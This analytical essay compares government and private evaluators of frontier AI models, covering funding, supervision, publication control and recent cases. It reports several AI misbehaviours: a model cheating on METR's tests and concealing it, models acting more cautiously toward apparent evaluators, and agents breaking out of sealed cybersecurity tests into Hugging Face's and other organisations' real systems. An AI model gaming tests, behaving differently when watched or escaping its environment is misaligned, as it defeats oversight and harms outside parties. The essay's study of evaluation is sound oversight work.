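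A government with exclusive knowledge of what the strongest models can do might hide a danger, exploit a capability or punish a developer it disliked. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court cases have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The paper therefore recommends that private auditors evaluate models under federal oversight.

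However, a president who could pressure government examiners could also pressure the officials who license private ones. Suppose each evaluator has a 50% chance of giving in to pressure to suppress a finding. With three independent evaluators, the chance that all of them give in is 12.5%. But if all three need a licence from the same official, a single threat could silence them all, and the chance might be close to 50% again. Private auditing disperses power only if evaluators can publish without permission and appeal against the loss of a licence. AB 1405 partly meets these conditions by requiring written notice of removal from the registry and a chance to contest it.

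Even if all three arguments are right, they support employing the examiners privately. They don't support letting the developer pay or choose them, because a government could hire the same experts and let them work just as quickly.

### Pooling the money

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, has said that companies and governments should pool the money for evaluators. Anthropic has also endorsed pooling, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Such a pool would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, except that the clearinghouse's fee structure would be opt-in.

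Auditors paid from an opt-in pool can still lose income over a harsh report, because a developer can leave the pool. Suppose that five developers each spend $10 million a year on evaluations and ten evaluators share the work equally, so that each evaluator earns $1 million from each developer. If a developer drops an evaluator over a harsh report, the evaluator loses $1 million, or 20% of its income. If the developers instead pay into a pool and one of them leaves over the same report, the evaluator still loses $1 million. The other nine evaluators also lose $1 million each, so they may press it to soften its future reports.

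A developer would at least find it more embarrassing to leave a public scheme than to decline to renew a private contract. Pooled funding would also help an evaluator with only one client, which would otherwise lose all its income if that client left. But only a compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to leave.

Paying auditors from a pooled fund changes whom they want to please, but not how much they gain from working hard. To encourage thoroughness, the fund would also have to reward work that holds up under a later check, as in Bova and colleagues' vigilant scheme. Pooling could do more to improve evaluations, because the fund could buy an expensive tool once and let every evaluator use it.

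California's experts suggest a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service, according to CalMatters. A 10% surcharge would add $200,000 to the price of a $2 million audit and $400,000 to that of a $4 million audit, giving developers a slightly stronger reason to prefer the smaller one. A levy on developers' revenue or computing power could raise the same amount without making thorough audits more expensive.

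### Assigning auditors to developers

If a clearinghouse or a state agency assigned the auditors, developers could no longer shop for a favourable report or reward a lenient one with the next contract. Mayhew and Pike's laboratory experiment on who hires the auditor supports this remedy.

The small number of evaluators would limit the benefit. If only three organisations could properly test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, each would examine the same developer about one time in three, and both sides would know they would meet again. The developer could still be helpful to an evaluator it liked and slow to answer one it didn't. The clearinghouse might reduce such favouritism by recording how long each developer took to provide access.

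Purely random assignment could also discourage evaluators from improving. An evaluator with excellent new tests would get no more work than one that had not updated its tests for two years. The clearinghouse could instead set a minimum standard and then give more assignments to evaluators that found more of the flaws planted in test models. This would reward both better tools and careful use of them.

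### Making insurers pay

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that chose a careless evaluator could lose its own money if the model later caused harm. As the buyer of the evaluation, the insurer would therefore have a direct financial interest in finding flaws, which a developer often lacks and a central fund does not automatically have.

However, the insurer would care only about losses its policy covers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a more thorough evaluation would halve that chance. The public would gain 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million on average. If the policy covered only the first $1 billion, the insurer would gain 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million, so it would not pay for the evaluation if the extra work cost $6 million. The insurer would value better detection at a tenth of its value to the public. This is well below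 the level of about a third at which the contractor fell behind the public employee in the earlier example based on Hart and colleagues' theory.

The insurer's interest would be smaller still if victims could not prove that the model had caused the harm. An insurer might also raise the premium for an uncertain danger, or exclude it from the policy, without paying anyone to investigate it. Insurance should therefore work best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Insurers would soon have claims data on these harms and could learn which evaluators' reports predicted losses. They would have few claims to learn from for rare catastrophes, and the public would bear the largest losses.

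Insurers would gain from better tests because they could price policies more accurately. But a rival could copy a published test without sharing the cost, so each insurer would probably invest too little in developing tests. A shared research fund would be useful even if insurers paid for the evaluations themselves.

### Supervising the auditors

A supervisor with a good chance of discovering poor work could give auditors a reason to be thorough, whoever pays them. AB 1405 relies heavily on complaints to discover such work. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the Government Operations Agency may investigate and remove an auditor from the registry. But outsiders will often not see the audit report, and a developer has no reason to complain about a lenient audit. The most useful complaints would probably come from the auditor's own staff, and the law forbids auditors from retaliating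 against employees who report violations.

Neither California law requires officials to repeat any audits. After a disaster, investigators could examine the documents that auditors keep for ten years, which may deter some carelessness. But an auditor that kept tidy records of a shallow search could pass an inspection of its files, and only a fresh search of the model would reveal what the auditor missed.

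A modest programme of repeat evaluations might be affordable. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the law to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If repeating an evaluation cost $500,000, another $2 million a year would pay for four. That would be a substantial sample among a handful of frontier developers, though a small one in an industry with hundreds of auditees, as in Gujarat.

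Siegel Singh suggests a cheaper form of supervision, in which evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality. Competing evaluators have the skills and a motive to find mistakes, but they might go easy on each other to avoid being criticised in return, and they could not openly share details that would help someone carry out an attack. In those cases a public supervisor would have to examine the model itself, and SB 813 and AB 1405 give California's agency no power to demand access.

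## How AI evaluators have acted so far

Pay, funding and legal powers determine what pressures evaluators face, but not how they respond. Outsiders can judge the response by whether an evaluator publishes findings that the developer dislikes, admits the limits and errors of its own work, builds new tests as models outgrow the old ones, and obtains enough access and time to search properly. All four signs are imperfect. For example, an evaluator that admits many mistakes could be careless or unusually honest, and one that publishes an embarrassing finding may have missed a worse one.

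### Government institutes

AISI has been open about the weaknesses of its tests, including the misconfigured router in GPT-6 Astra's network exercise. It has also kept building harder tests. However, a developer may welcome official confirmation that its model is very capable.

From May 2025, AISI staff attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse roughly every week, using tools not available to the public, according to a summary of *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Weekly testing lets examiners check whether a fix worked and try again if it did not, but the long relationship could bias them.

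OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits CAISI with finding two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and says OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government staff can find faults a developer has missed. But OpenAI chose to publish this account, and a developer is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it could not fix.

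In its best-known critical report, published in September 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American models in performance and security. DeepSeek had not invited the evaluation, but CAISI did not need its permission because anyone could download the models. The US government also had reasons to welcome the result. A harsh public report on an American developer that had shared an unreleased model would be better evidence of independence. Outsiders can read only some of CAISI's evaluations, so it may have written a harsh report on such a developer without publishing it.

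### METR's measurements

METR is best known for estimating a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the rules did not allow. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The table shows how much the estimate in METR (2026) depends on how one treats the attempts in which the model cheated.

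| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR stated that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It could have published only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, and few readers would have known about the others. The model had cheated on the test, and the highest estimate was also far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks to measure ability.

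METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an evaluator whose own tests have stopped working has to trust the company it is examining more.

METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI noticed and reported cheating and concealment, it would probably notice something worse. But METR acknowledges that a later model that misbehaved less might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release can't distinguish between these possibilities, so evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

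OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, as with METR's report on GPT-5 a year earlier. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was only for confidential information, and that it had not changed any of its conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

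METR has responded to the limits of its tests partly by changing what it examines. Earlier in 2026 it did a broader risk assessment with access to internal models at four developers. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that repeating such company-wide assessments regularly is much more promising than examining each model when it goes on sale, at least for dangers from misaligned models.

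Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered people who seemed to work at AI companies more cautiously, though the average effect was small. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A model may therefore behave better for an evaluator it recognises than for the public, whoever employs the evaluator.

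METR and Transluce both worked on new methods without a developer paying them per evaluation. This counts against the idea that evaluators improve their tests only when customers will pay more for better ones. Donors and other researchers may provide enough encouragement, at least while the field is small and new methods attract attention.

### Criticism of Anthropic

METR has published several findings that a developer would probably not welcome. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report on the risks from AI systems that automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked one way AI could substantially speed up research.

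Anthropic staff helped METR with its criticism of the company by answering more than two dozen questions about the report and sharing a draft of an internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access for a study of how much AI was accelerating the company's work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

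METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The main evidence was a capability index on which Anthropic's scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR also published the results of other ways of analysing the data, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times and made its estimate less impressive but more believable. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. This could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

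Readers can't check most of the work because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had secured the right to disclose this and to explain which findings depended on the missing evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made checking harder but defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

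His second reason is serious, because publishing how to speed up progress could increase the danger that METR was studying. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. A government institute with secret clearance and no product to sell could read the full version and check whether the conclusions followed from it, without repeating the eleven weeks of work.

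The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator who saw only the public report could not have found the discrepancy between the two versions.

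### The Hugging Face review

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its internal records of the attack. The researchers had much less time than METR later had at Anthropic. They planned a two-day visit but ended up spending six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

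Three researchers spending six days each amounts to 18 working days on site, compared with about 135 for the Anthropic study. They could do some analysis elsewhere, so the true difference may be smaller. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and admitted in their report that these have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

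The researchers acknowledged that in drafting, editing and redacting their report, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. After hearing from OpenAI, they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings.

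METR takes no payment for such work, so a fee can't explain this caution. The researchers may have been right to be cautious, since a harsher report could have led to fewer investigations and less public knowledge. Still, this is a clear example of access influencing how an evaluator writes. A government institute that depended on voluntary access would face the same choice, and might be less willing to explain its choice publicly.

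### Commercial evaluators

The public knows least about the conduct of evaluators who sell their services. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models escaped from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is investigating. OpenAI's statement *Third-Party Cyber Evaluations Involving OpenAI Models* covers incidents in tests by outside evaluators and new safeguards for such tests.

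These disclosures came from developers, so they are weak evidence of how candid the commercial evaluators are. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a firm such as Irregular found a fault in a test it ran for a client, it might need permission to disclose it. Its silence could reflect its contract rather than a wish to hide the mistake. AISI had no such client when it disclosed its router fault.

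Accidents of this kind also complicate the case for tougher tests. Evaluators learn more from a realistic environment with few safeguards, but a setup mistake there can harm people outside the test. A careful evaluator has to secure the test environment as well as examine the model, and a client in a hurry may resist paying for both.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the evaluation directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide contrasts this with the open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. It is too early to judge Faculty's conduct, but Accenture could lose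 other business as well as the evaluation fee if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorated.

### The promise of employee-like access

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies. He promised them access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

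Negotiations soon turned to who would control publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published in September. They would give developers time to fix problems before an evaluator reports them. A delay can protect the public if criminals could exploit the flaw, but without a fixed limit, the developer could postpone a report until people had lost interest.

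As recently as October 5, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

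Anthropic's distinction would give the least freedom to the evaluators who most need to win its confidence. A new firm might be agreeable in its first few evaluations in the hope of better terms later. If the companies also bar embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once, as they have discussed, a new firm would find it harder to gain a second client and depend less on the first. The restriction would protect trade secrets but also stop evaluators from using what they learned at one company to find problems at another.

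OpenAI announced its first four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. That week California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control over its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The next table draws on Mother Jones' account and on the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

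| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
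| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Under these terms, METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and six people working for four months could examine far more than the three Hugging Face reviewers could. But the evaluators will have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to additional employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

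Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks much like ordinary contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI once considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale at that price would still tempt an evaluator's owners much more than any evaluation fee.

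Apollo may not publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something is missing, whereas the investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's theory of secret ratings can't tell whether anything is. But readers would not know whether the missing statement was alarming or trivial, and a company could refuse so often that they could learn little from its refusals.

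More access could make auditors less willing to criticise a company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that an auditor who has a desk at the company and goes to the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become friends. Four-month projects limit this risk better than permanent posts, though they give evaluators less time to learn how the company works.

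### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter and posts online, they said the company had used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

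OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was still finalising contracts with outside evaluators. It would not discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

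Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged breach involved confidential information reaching an outside safety organisation. He says most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but popular opinion is poor evidence of what happened. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't fairly publish, and the researchers may have believed their conversations were part of their job.

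The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account is right. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni told readers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. An employee who is unsure what they are allowed to say may tell an evaluator nothing. Evaluators would then miss hints about what to investigate, and no one reading their reports would notice. Government examiners who interview staff under a voluntary agreement could lose the same information. They would have an advantage only if the law protected employees who spoke to them.

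### Why these cases do not rank the two types

METR has provided the best public evidence of independence. It has published criticism of Anthropic, admitted that its own measurements failed, and explained how developers influenced its reports. But METR does not charge developers, so its record is weak evidence of how auditors who depend on developers' fees would act. It is also one organisation, and its conduct may reflect the particular people who run it.

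Developers also choose which evaluators get access. They might avoid harsh evaluators, or invite a respected critic because a critic's favourable report is worth more. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access after METR had criticised Anthropic's February report, so a bad review does not always end an evaluator's access. Nobody can observe how rejected evaluators would have behaved.

AISI and METR also do different work. AISI has tested attacks on simulated networks and the strength of safeguards, while METR has increasingly reviewed developers' arguments about risk. An evaluator can publish a flaw in an argument without endangering anyone, but might have to withhold a method for getting past a safeguard. AISI could therefore be just as critical in private and still publish fewer unwelcome findings. The evaluators also work together. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to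 the EU AI Office, so some of the credit for one body's tests may belong to another.

Counting unwelcome findings would be misleading even if every evaluator published everything, because the count depends on how many of the models are flawed. Suppose one evaluator examines ten models, five of which have a serious flaw, and finds four of the flaws. Another examines ten models and finds the only serious flaw among them. The first publishes four times as many critical reports, even though it missed one flaw and the second missed none.

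Outsiders seldom find out when an evaluator has missed a danger. An incident can reveal one, but they would also need to know who tested the model beforehand and whether those evaluators looked for that kind of behaviour. Even a good test may fail to predict an incident for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's effort. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the particular settings tested.

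### What a fair comparison would record

Until somebody runs a controlled trial, evaluators and developers could keep records that would make ordinary evaluations easier to compare. For each evaluation, the most useful ones would be:

- which evaluators asked for access, and which of them the developer refused;
- the model version, the safeguards in place, the dates of access, and the staff time and computing budget;
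- the data, interviews and tests that the evaluator requested but did not get;
- every change between the first draft and the published report, with the reason for it and who asked for it;
- payments, free computing and any other business between the two sides;
- which tests were new, and what they found that older tests had missed;
- serious flaws that came to light later, and whether the evaluator had searched for them.

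Some of this information would have to stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators publish redacted reports and give the full ones to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. A regulator that kept both versions could measure how much developers' comments softened each report, then compare salaried evaluators with contracted ones. The same paper recommends that evaluators state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This would keep researchers from blaming an evaluator for a danger that appeared only after the developer changed the model.

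The most informative cases would be ones where a government institute and a private evaluator separately searched the same model with equal access and time. Suppose the institute found 12 flaws, the private evaluator found 10, and six appeared on both lists. The institute found six of the private evaluator's 10, or 60%, and the private evaluator found six of the institute's 12, or 50%. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here it suggests a total of about 12 × 10/6 = 20 flaws. The two evaluators together found 16 of these, so about four probably remained.

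This estimate assumes that all the flaws are equally easy to find and that neither evaluator knows what the other is doing. If both mostly found the obvious flaws, their lists would overlap more and the estimate of what remained would be too low. Separating the effect of public employment from the talent of a particular team would also take many such pairs. But repeating the comparison every year would show whose tests were keeping up with new models, which no evaluator's published reports can show by themselves.
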